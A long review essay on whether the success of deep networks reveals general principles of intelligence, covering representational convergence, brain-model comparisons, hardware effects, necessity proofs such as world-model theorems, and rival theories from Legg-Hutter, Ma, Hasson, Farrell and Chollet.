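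*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about architecture. A world model predicts what a scene will look like after an action, such as pushing a block. The researchers trained the same kind of predictor on top of several ready-made vision networks. When the vision networks were transformers, the predictors' representations usually grew more alike during training, even if the transformers had learned quite different tasks. The representations of the predictor built on a convolutional network remained different from the others.

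The Platonic hypothesis allows weak models to differ, and the convolutional version did plan poorly in some environments, succeeding in 26% of block-pushing trials against 90% for the reference model. But in a maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based versions, and its representations still didn't match. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly constrains the convergence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable system must reach the same representation.

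### Translation without paired examples

Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from translating one model's representations into another's. Translation methods usually learn from pairs, such as the two models' representations of the same sentence. But if the distances between representations are the same in both models, pairs should be unnecessary. Similarly, someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same towns, one of them turned sideways, using only the distances between towns, as long as the towns don't form a symmetrical pattern.

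In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between models that convert text into lists of numbers, without giving it any sentence in both models' versions. In the best cases, the translated list had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the second model's own list for the same text. The models differed in size, architecture and training data, so the result is hard to explain as an accident of one network. But all of them had learned from human text, which could be the source of the shared structure.

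Matching across pictures and words works on a smaller scale. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues, who matched the classes of a vision model with the words of a language model using only the similarities within each model. With ten classes, they got up to 100% of the matches right. A classifier built this way, without any labelled pictures, classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Koepke and colleagues would expect agreement on ten broad categories like these.

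The same method also works between people. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. For each person, they trained a program to turn scans into representations that stayed the same when the person saw a picture again. They then looked for rotations that lined up one person's representations with another's, without using any pictures that both had seen. They tested the rotations on 515 pictures that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a picture, the method ranked the other person's response to the same picture first 78% of the time, compared with about 0.2% by chance. Methods that learned from shared pictures reached about 88%.

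A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so the different people's representations must have had nearly the same shape. The result shows that researchers can recover this shared geometry without paired data. But human brains have the same basic anatomy and develop in similar surroundings, and the experiment can't determine whether the geometry comes from human biology, from the photographs or from a principle that would also apply to other minds.

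### Predicting the visual cortex

Comparisons between brains and artificial networks usually rely on prediction. Researchers show the same pictures to a person or monkey and to a network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each recorded brain response:

predicted response = w_1 × unit 1 + w_2 × unit 2 + ...

Researchers compare a network with a brain by showing both the same pictures and predicting each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. They fit the weights on some of the pictures and test the predictions on others. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues did this for neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late visual area important for recognizing objects. The top layer of a network built to recognize objects predicted 48.5% of the variation in the neurons' responses that wasn't noise. Nobody had fitted the network's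 own weights to brain data, so many researchers took this as a sign that recognizing objects requires representations like the brain's.

In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 models to find out what makes a network good at predicting human brain scans. When other factors were the same, convolutional networks did about as well as transformers, and networks trained on images alone did about as well as networks also trained on captions. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference, which favours the view that good predictions come from the data.

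In 2025 Atlas Kazemian and colleagues reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion by studying untrained networks. They increased the number of features in each layer while pooling the image into fewer positions, and found that very wide convolutional networks with random filters could predict activity in the visual cortex about as well as some trained networks. Widening transformers or fully connected networks in the same way helped little. In this study, most of the similarity to the brain came from the convolutional architecture, before the network had seen any pictures.

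These findings are compatible because Conwell and colleagues compared networks trained on large numbers of photographs, while Kazemian and colleagues compared networks without that training. A convolutional network is built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, whereas a transformer has to learn this from its data. After enough training, both can predict the brain equally well. Architecture and data can therefore partly replace each other, as they did in comparisons of image classifiers trained on small and large datasets. But if a network with random filters predicts the brain nearly as well as one that can recognize objects, good predictions are weak evidence that a network recognizes objects as the brain does.

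Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted the brain equally well even though the models' representations clearly differed, which they took to suggest that the fitting method is too flexible. A weighted sum of thousands of units can use whatever helps the prediction and ignore the rest.

### The objection from controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a more general criticism in a 2023 paper on deep networks as models of human vision. They argued that prediction scores on ordinary photographs can't show why a prediction succeeds. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, since things shaped like cats also have fur. A network that relies on fur could therefore predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Telling the two apart requires varying shape and texture separately, as psychologists do in controlled experiments. According to Bowers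 and colleagues, deep networks account for few of the findings from such experiments.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, their answer matched the shape about 96% of the time. For a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the figure was 22%.

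Networks have since become more like people in this respect. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time. This fits the Platonic hypothesis, because a larger model trained on more data moved closer to human perception. But it doesn't answer the methodological objection, since the earlier networks also had good prediction scores while relying on the wrong feature.

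Studies of language raise similar problems. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Of these, 22 used fitted predictions. Larger models usually predicted the scans better, and López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that models and brains may share abstract structure. But in one of the studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once they accounted for width. Width had inflated CKA scores in a similar way.

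Another study in the review found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training kept improving the model's predictions of text but not its predictions of brain responses. If brains and models were approaching the same ideal, models should keep becoming more like brains as they improve. Beyond a certain point, a language model may become less humanlike as it gets better, because it learns from billions of words, more than anyone reads.

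### What convergence could show

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they converge to. The 2026 tests suggest that "overwhelming" is too strong unless it refers to convergence on broad categories. If later work does establish detailed convergence among learners with different architectures, data and senses, it would be hard to attribute the shared representation to any one dataset or design. It would reflect something more general, probably the structure of the physical world.

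Even if networks and brains arrived at the same representation, that would not make it a principle of intelligence. A satellite and a surveyor can use different methods and still produce the same map of a city, because the city is the same. Similarly, a shared representation of animals might reflect what animals are like and reveal very little about how a mind should learn. To test for a principle, researchers would need environments with different regularities, including artificial ones. If there is a principle, the contents of the representations should change between environments while the way successful learners organize them stays the same.

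Similarity also doesn't show how a system uses its representations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they mistake a horse for a dog in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the pattern represents dogs or dogs and some horses. One has to know how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren recommend tracing causes inside a model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped a model's representation of Texas for one of California and the model named a different capital. Similarity scores can't replace such experiments, and they may also fail to distinguish reusable parts from a fractured entangled representation.

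A lack of convergence would not rule out every principle either. If intelligence requires a system to keep useful information and discard the rest, a bat and a person should keep different information, because they have different senses and needs. Even two systems with the same input could follow that principle and still differ in which things they represent as similar, if one has to recognize faces and the other has to avoid obstacles.

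## Whether success can establish a principle of intelligence

Observing deep networks, or comparing them with brains, can't by itself support a claim about every possible mind. That takes an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Deep networks succeed at a wide range of tasks.
2. The best explanation of their success is that they have some property P.
3. What explains success in deep networks also holds for intelligent systems in general.

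The conclusion is that P (hierarchical composition, compression or something else) is a principle of intelligence. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) proposes two such principles and expresses the hope that principles of this kind will explain "all existing intelligent systems, artificial or natural". That hope depends on generalizing from networks to other minds, which needs separate evidence.

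### Which tasks count as success

In 2026, networks clearly succeed widely, since similar methods work for photographs, text, games and proofs. But people choose the tasks, and they tend to choose ones that matter to them and that come with plenty of examples or an easy way to check answers. On the 16 tables of data that Teney and colleagues tested, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees. If researchers had measured progress mainly on such tables, they might have looked for the principles of intelligence in decision trees.

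The choice of tasks also affects what successful systems have in common. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent must have certain internal structure to do well on certain families of tasks. Predicting the effects of actions requires a predictive model, and acting on hidden information requires memory. But no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its tasks never test. A property that all successful networks share may therefore come from the tasks they were tested on.

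Some tests are also too easy to pass. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), on the blog Error Statistics, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues think the evidence that networks recognize objects the way people do is remarkably weak, and call for severe tests. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Ordinary photographs don't severely test the claim that networks recognize shapes, because shape and texture usually go together in them.

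### Computation as a rival explanation

Perhaps networks succeed because they can use enormous amounts of computation, and P has little to do with it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of growing computation work best in the long run. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while many researchers were still trying to program human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving with more computation.

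The chess example counts against some candidates for P. Learning played only a small part in the 1997 program, so playing chess better than any human doesn't require a learned hierarchy of features.

But computation can't be the whole explanation, because a method has to use it. A lookup table doesn't generalize any better on a faster computer, and plain multilayer networks stayed well behind convolutional networks on ImageNet even after training on millions of photographs. Something must allow a method to turn computation into better results, and that could be P. Sutton writes that modern vision networks have discarded hand-designed features and keep only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution is itself an assumption about space that people built in. Vision transformers build in less spatial structure and do as well with enough data, which fits his view better.

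To separate the effect of P from the effect of computation, researchers have to compare systems that differ in P but use similar amounts of computation. The ARC Prize team came close to this when it tested the parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that the two-level design explained little of the model's success.

### Hardware that favoured one method

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a method can also win without being better, by suiting the available hardware and software. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in deep networks, to 1963, and convolutional networks to 1982. Researchers combined the two in 1989, but most of the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising.

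Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which many simple processors can do at the same time. Ordinary processors of the period worked through instructions one after another. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, suited the job much better. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same with two such cores and four graphics processors.

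The lottery may also have hurt ideas closer to the supposed principle. Researchers designed capsule networks partly to capture how the parts of an object fit together in space, which convolutional networks do poorly. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on hardware built for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers. If chip designers optimize for them, alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces text by removing noise, may never be tested fairly.

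Hardware helps explain why researchers developed deep networks, rather than other methods, at such a scale, but it doesn't explain why a trained network labels a new photograph correctly. The hardware lottery is therefore compatible with the claim that P helps networks, but it weakens the claim that intelligence needs P, because rival methods may have failed only for lack of suitable machines. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

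Comparing networks with brains doesn't remove this difficulty. Like a network, a brain consists of many simple units working in parallel, so some of their similarities may come from parallel hardware rather than from intelligence.

### Different mechanisms for the same job

Even if a principle P explains the success of deep networks, other minds might work without it, because quite different mechanisms can do the same job. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two clocks that look identical from the outside and both tell the time, although one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. You can't learn how one clock works by opening the other.

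Guest and Martin argue that researchers who compare networks with brains often overlook this. On their reconstruction, these researchers assume that any model that correlates with human behaviour or brain data does what humans do, and so conclude that a particular model does what humans do because it correlates with those data. The argument is valid, but the assumption is false, as the clocks show. Researchers can defend only the reverse, that a model that does what humans do will correlate with human data. Inferring from this and a correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

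*Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives a simple example of an invalid inference. Suppose Socrates is in a foul mood whenever he gets up early. If he is in a foul mood, it doesn't follow that he got up early, since something else may have upset him.

An argument that P is a principle of intelligence can take the same form. If P is a principle, successful systems should have it. Deep networks are successful and have it, so P is a principle.

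Guest and Martin also object to how the field treats failures. When a network misclassifies an image that a person finds obvious, researchers usually change the training or the design, or look for something human in the mistake, rather than conclude that networks are unlike people. Adjusting a model after a failure is normal in science, but if failures never count against a claim, successes are much weaker evidence for it.

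### Inference to the best explanation

One reply is that scientists rarely try to deduce their theories from data. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a typical rash also reasons from an effect to a possible cause. This is inference to the best explanation, or abduction, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that it has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They add that it works only if the candidate explanations include a good one, and they suspect that research on networks and brains may not have one yet.

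Probability theory shows when such an inference is strong:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if P is a principle ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that P is a principle. If networks with P had a 90% chance of succeeding if P is a principle and a 60% chance if it isn't, their success would raise the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the second figure were 9%, the odds would rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%. The rival explanations matter because they raise that second figure. If photographs happen to be hierarchical, or if the hardware favoured layered networks, we should expect successful hierarchical networks whether or not other minds need hierarchy.

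Each further success adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten independent successes that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would raise even odds to about 58 to 1, but successes in translation, programming and mathematics aren't independent when the systems share a design, similar hardware and much of their training data. A system built differently that also turned out to have P would add more evidence.

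### Whether hard tasks force similar solutions

Networks trained only to label photographs turned out to predict the responses of neurons in several visual areas. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that this success would be very improbable unless the networks and the brain faced similar constraints. They report that untrained networks, shallower networks and neurons from other brain areas all predicted the responses less well. The very wide untrained networks that Kazemian and colleagues studied weaken the contrast between trained and untrained networks.

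Cao and Yamins explain the similarity by arguing that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and that any two of those solutions are likely to be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle, and they count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Similarly, fins evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals.

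Under this definition, a harder task leaves fewer possible functions, but it doesn't necessarily leave fewer possible mechanisms. For example, there are 256 functions that assign yes or no to each of the eight combinations of three bits. A task that fixes the answers for three combinations leaves 32 of these functions, and a harder one that fixes six leaves four. Fixing all eight leaves a single function, but any number of different circuits can compute it. A hard task therefore limits the mechanism only if something else, such as a limit on size or energy, rules out most alternatives. Cao and Yamins do assume a fixed type of architecture, and they expect the method to work best with networks just large enough for their task.

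*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) makes a different objection, that a few very different solutions can be more diverse than many nearly identical ones. Suppose a task has nine similar solutions and one unusual one, and a harder version eliminates eight of the similar ones. The two that remain have little in common.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed different internal structures, although in most runs the units behind one rhythm stayed relatively independent of the rest. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, cite a study of recurrent networks by Ann Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made different networks more alike in how their activity changed over time but less alike in their weights. So a hard task may determine how a computation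 unfolds without determining the weights that carry it out.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version of the principle. Suppose a linear formula can convert one network's activity into another's, both at a given layer and at the next. Let d be the number of units in that layer of the first network, and m the smallest number that any network of the same general design must use there to solve the task. Then

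share of units with a direct counterpart in the other network ≥ m / d

If the layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800, at least 80% of its units have counterparts, but the guarantee falls to 10% if the task requires only 100. Another theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two of them agree at the last layer, they must also agree at earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions, because an early mismatch would grow at each nonlinear step.

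Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether trained networks and brains are minimal, and whether training avoids the rare exceptions. The two skull-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues compared don't contradict the theorem, because drawing one picture is an easy task and the trained network seemed to have redundant parts.

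Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem applies only to systems that solve the same task. It could justify using a network that recognizes objects to draw conclusions about a monkey that also recognizes them, but not about a mind that never has to recognize objects. It also would not show whether the mechanism shared by the network and the monkey is a principle of intelligence or a consequence of what photographs are like.

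### What birds and aircraft share

Flight offers a clearer case of separating principles from accidents. Someone who had seen only birds fly would find that every flier had feathers, flapped its wings and generated lift. Counting more birds would never show which of these mattered. Bats fly without feathers, and gliders fly without flapping, but all of them need lift. In level flight, lift has to balance the flier's weight:

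weight = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. With plausible values, a one-kilogram gull has to fly at about 10 metres per second to stay up, and a 70-tonne airliner at about 230. The same equation covers both because it describes how air behaves around a wing, whatever the wing is made of. Its scope is limited, since balloons stay up without wings, and wings would be useless on the Moon, which has almost no air.

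Claims that a property is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful for a task require different evidence. A property is necessary if nothing can do the task without it, as lift is for level flight on wings. It is sufficient if everything that has it can do the task. Feathered wings aren't sufficient for flight, since ostriches have them but can't fly. A property is merely helpful if it improves performance but isn't necessary, like a tail on an aircraft.

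| Claim about P | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | A proof that no system can succeed without P, or repeated failure of very different systems that lack it | One system that succeeds without P |
| Sufficient | Success whenever P is present, whatever else changes | One system that has P and fails |
| Helpful | Better results or fewer examples with P than without it, at equal computation | No gain, or a loss, in most environments |

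If deep networks succeed when a property P is present, this directly shows only that P is compatible with success. Experiments that add or remove P can show that it helps. Such experiments have shown that hierarchical composition is not enough for success, because deep networks failed to learn hierarchical data whose lower levels didn't correlate with the label.

### Proving that a property is necessary

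*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of evidence for necessity. It considers any agent that can pursue many-step goals nearly as well as the best possible agent. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must pull the lever 100 times and choose one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches near 70, so we can estimate from its choices how often the lever works.

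Repeating this for every action and outcome produces a world model. If the agent achieves goals of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in an estimated probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the rules never change and that every state is reachable from every other. It doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training, or on the success of any existing system.

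The result's limits make it more informative. An agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need such a model, so the need for one comes from planning ahead, not from competence in general. And the agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone could extract one from its choices. Two agents could store that information in completely different ways, so the theorem is compatible with multiple realizability. Nayebi extends the approach to agents that do well only on average and can't see everything. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that if agents have to work out from their own history which environment they are in, their memory must contain that information.

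### A learner in a scrambled world

We can also test a supposed principle by imagining a world that lacks the regularities of ours. A simple world might have 1,000 switches, each on or off. In the local version, the switches form a ring, and each switch's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. In the scrambled version, each switch's next state depends on three switches chosen at random, and these connections never change. After six steps, a switch's state depends on 13 of the original states in the local version and as many as 3^6, or 729, in the scrambled one.

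A preference for nearby things is useless in the scrambled world, and rearranging the switches would not help, because no arrangement puts all the connected ones side by side. In a photograph with shuffled pixels, by contrast, undoing the shuffle brings the neighbours back together. Sutton regards space, objects and symmetries as part of the outside world, which a mind should discover for itself, and this example supports his view of space.

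Assuming that each part depends on only a few others would still help greatly. There are about 166 million ways to choose three switches and 256 possible rules for each choice, or about 43 billion possibilities for each switch. Picking one takes about 35 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary function of 1,000 switches would take 2^1000 bits. A learner that assumed three connections could usually find a switch's rule from a few hundred varied observations, if it had time to search. Working in stages would also help, because the learner could predict six steps ahead by applying the 1,000 small rules six times instead of learning one function of 729 inputs. Reusing a single rule would help only if many switches followed the same one.

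The theorem about world models doesn't assume locality either. If the learner could flip some of the switches and had goals many steps ahead, it would still need a predictive model, as long as the theorem's other conditions held. It would also need some inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply for any world. But if every switch depended on all 1,000 in an arbitrary way, no feasible amount of data would be enough to learn the rules. Learning therefore relies on sparse dependence, which is a fact about the world, though a much more general one than locality.

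This thought experiment concerns what a learner would need once it existed, not whether one could arise in the scrambled world. Simon's parable of the watchmakers suggests that complex things form from stable parts. In the scrambled world, a disturbance to one switch could soon affect switches everywhere, so a body or a brain might never hold together. If so, every mind that arises naturally may live in a world with mostly local physics, and a preference for nearby things could be useful to all of them even if learning itself doesn't require it.

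## What each answer implies for theories of intelligence

If some properties help a learner in almost any world, one can try to define intelligence by success across many worlds. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind.

### Universal intelligence

For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent receives observations and numerical rewards from an environment and responds with actions. The environment can be anything with rules that a program can describe, such as a game of chess or a bet on tossed coins, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

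Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all such environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. As with the programs in Solomonoff's predictor, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard Occam's razor as part of intelligence. For example, someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

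Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it can do only one thing. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. If deep networks succeed only because photographs and text happen to suit them, they are narrow like Deep Blue. Their success bears on universal intelligence only if they can exploit simple regularities of almost any kind, which is the principle answer.

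No experiment can refute a definition, but a definition loses its value if its results depend on an arbitrary choice. Υ depends on the choice of programming language, or "reference machine", used to define Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem because changing the language changes any complexity by at most a constant. That is true for prediction, where the constant adds only a limited number of mistakes. But a constant of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight in Υ by a million, and no amount of data will correct it.

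Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that by choosing the language, they could bring the score of any computable behaviour, however foolish, as close as they liked to the maximum. They did this by constructing a language that puts great weight on one world, which gives normal rewards as long as the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour and nothing ever again once it deviates. They could also choose a language that brings the score of AIXI, the best possible agent under the original language, close to the minimum.

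Such languages are contrived, and a defender could insist on a natural one, but Leike and Hutter know of no accepted way to decide which languages are natural. One could choose a language that states our world's regularities briefly, but the definition would then contain a fact about the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, endorsing the emphasis on many environments but rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor.

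### Parsimony and self-consistency

Yi Ma, Doris Tsao and Heung-Yeung Shum argue in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* that an intelligent system finds the few dimensions along which its observations really vary and stores them in a compact, organized form. They call this principle parsimony. Because they want principles that a real system could follow, they don't require the shortest possible description, which no system could compute and which would lack the structure that makes a description easy to use.

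They measure parsimony by the rate reduction:

ΔR = bits to code an example from the whole collection − average bits to code one from a single class

Suppose cats' representations lie along one line and dogs' along another, and coding a position on either line to a set precision takes 3 bits. If the two lines coincide, coding an animal from the whole collection also takes 3 bits, so the reduction, ΔR, is zero. If the lines are at right angles, coding an animal from the whole collection takes about 5 bits, so ΔR is about 2 bits. Increasing ΔR therefore keeps each class compact while separating it from the others.

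A system can increase ΔR by adjusting its representations in small steps. Ma and his co-authors found that each step works much like a layer of a standard network: it multiplies the input by tables of weights, then adds the original input back in. If shifted copies of an image must count as equivalent, the multiplications become convolutions. A similar calculation leads to something like a transformer's attention layer. The researchers speculate that the architectures that survived years of trial and error are the ones that compress data most effectively in this way.

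Parsimony alone could discard too much detail. A classifier might represent every dog by the same point, losing its breed and posture. The second principle, self-consistency, requires the system to be able to regenerate what it sensed. Since the system has access to the world only through its own representations, it encodes the regenerated input and compares that code with the original. One part of the system learns to detect differences between the two codes, and another learns to remove them.

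Ma and his co-authors say that intelligence would be impossible without parsimony, because a world without low-dimensional structure would contain nothing worth learning. This shows that an intelligent system must exploit structure, but not that it must maximize ΔR or check itself by regenerating its input. Ordinary language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, appear to be capable without doing either, which would be evidence against both requirements.

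*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that develops the same ideas, compares one of the derived architectures with GPT-2. A version with 110 million weights had an average loss of 4.84 on four collections of text, against 4.26 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million. A version with 655 million weights did better than GPT-2, at 4.02. It is impressive that a network derived from a theory of compression comes this close. But the version that overtook GPT-2, a design from 2019, had about five times as many weights, which suggests that standard transformers do something useful that the theory leaves out.

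The book credits compression with building memory and empirical knowledge, but leaves open whether compression is enough for abstraction and logical deduction. It proposes three tests, named after Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing and Karl Popper. A system passes the first if it can correct its own knowledge, the second if it understands abstract concepts instead of memorizing examples, and the third if it can form new hypotheses and test them.

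### Direct fit to nature

In a very different theory, most of the success comes from the data. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and deep networks both adjust an enormous number of connections until their behaviour fits an enormous number of examples. Neither has to discover the rules that produced the examples. Evolution fits species to their surroundings in the same blind way, and the results can look elegantly designed.

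Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network of about 180,000 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed outside it, where the sine formula would still have worked. They then used a curve that followed a sine wave only in the middle and varied arbitrarily elsewhere. After training on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, the same network predicted new points well over the whole range, while the sine formula worked only in the middle. If the real world is more like the second curve, a learner with enough examples can predict well without rules.

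Hasson and colleagues use face recognition as a real example. A network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people scored 95 to 99% on standard tests and could recognize people who were not in its training data. They expect that the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. The density and variety of the training examples limit what the network can do.

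This theory depends on a weaker form of the data answer, in which the learner's properties also matter. Hasson and colleagues list five conditions for success. The world must have structure, and the learner must sample it densely and widely. The learner must also have a high-dimensional representation, a suitable objective and some regularization. Reliable performance far from any training example would count against the theory.

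The interpolation account is weakest in its assumption that the training examples are densely packed. The face network represents each face by 128 numbers. Because of the curse of dimensionality, even 200 million pictures scattered over 128 dimensions would leave hardly any new face with a close neighbour. Either real faces must vary in far fewer ways, or the network must combine what it learned from different pictures. Networks that learned the Random Hierarchy Model from one in 4,096 of the possible inputs did so by discovering which parts were interchangeable. Interpolation can explain a network's success once it has a representation in which similar cases lie close together, but much of what needs explaining is how the network learns that representation.

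### Large models as cultural technologies

Another version of the data answer concerns data that people made. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price combines what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can use without understanding the whole economy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on millions of earlier letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

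Farrell and colleagues reserve intelligence for agents, such as people and other animals, that perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals. They think large models summarize and reorganize what people have already found out, and that making the models bigger won't turn them into agents. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay, still calls it a category error to think that large models are becoming agents.

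If they are right, a language model's success reveals a great deal about culture but little about how a mind produces new knowledge. A theory of intelligence would still have to explain where the recorded knowledge came from. AlphaZero doesn't refute this view, since it learned chess without human games and is not a large model in their sense. The view would be hard to defend if large models regularly produced knowledge that was neither in the record nor obtainable by reorganizing it.

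### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, separates intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (whatever it has before it starts learning), its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

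Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill. AlphaZero played so many games of chess against itself that a person playing ten a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. Good human players are weaker than AlphaZero, but they learn from far fewer games, which makes them much better at learning chess on Chollet's definition.

This theory fits the match answer, because how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience depends on how well its priors suit the tasks. Chollet accepts that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and recommends comparing machines and people that start with similar priors. A learner equally efficient on every kind of task would count against this view, but the no-free-lunch theorems rule out such a learner.

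Counting priors is difficult. CompressARC learns from a single puzzle but benefits from layers that its designers chose for such puzzles, while a language model has a more general design and far more experience. Ranking the two requires a common scale for priors and experience, and there is no agreed way to count the bits of prior knowledge in a transformer's design. Any such count would also depend on the choice of programming language. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces entirely to it.

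### Empiricists and nativists

The role of priors is also part of a much older dispute between empiricists and nativists. Empiricists trace knowledge mainly to experience and general-purpose learning. Nativists think some knowledge of particular domains, above all grammar, is inborn. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little speech to work out a grammar from it, and so must start with strong expectations about what a language can be like.

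The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn grammar from text without having any built in. In The New York Times the same year, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull dismissed the models as a guide to the human mind. The experiments with altered English count against their claim about impossible languages, but not against their other objection, that people learn from far less data.

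The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a moderate empiricism, which allows that minds begin with general faculties such as memory, attention and imagination. He sees deep networks with similar components as support for this view. Moderate empiricists and nativists both accept that a learner needs inductive biases, so both can adopt the match answer. They disagree about whether those biases are specific to domains such as language.

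A network with only general biases that mastered grammar from as much speech as a child hears would be strong evidence against nativism. If such networks kept failing until someone built in knowledge of grammar, that would count against empiricism. The leading language models can't decide between the two views because they are trained on far more language than any child encounters. In vision, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* supports empiricism. Its simulations suggest that a generic system can learn to see by fitting how views change over time. This makes generic learning a viable explanation of how chicks learn, though chicks could still have more specific knowledge from birth.

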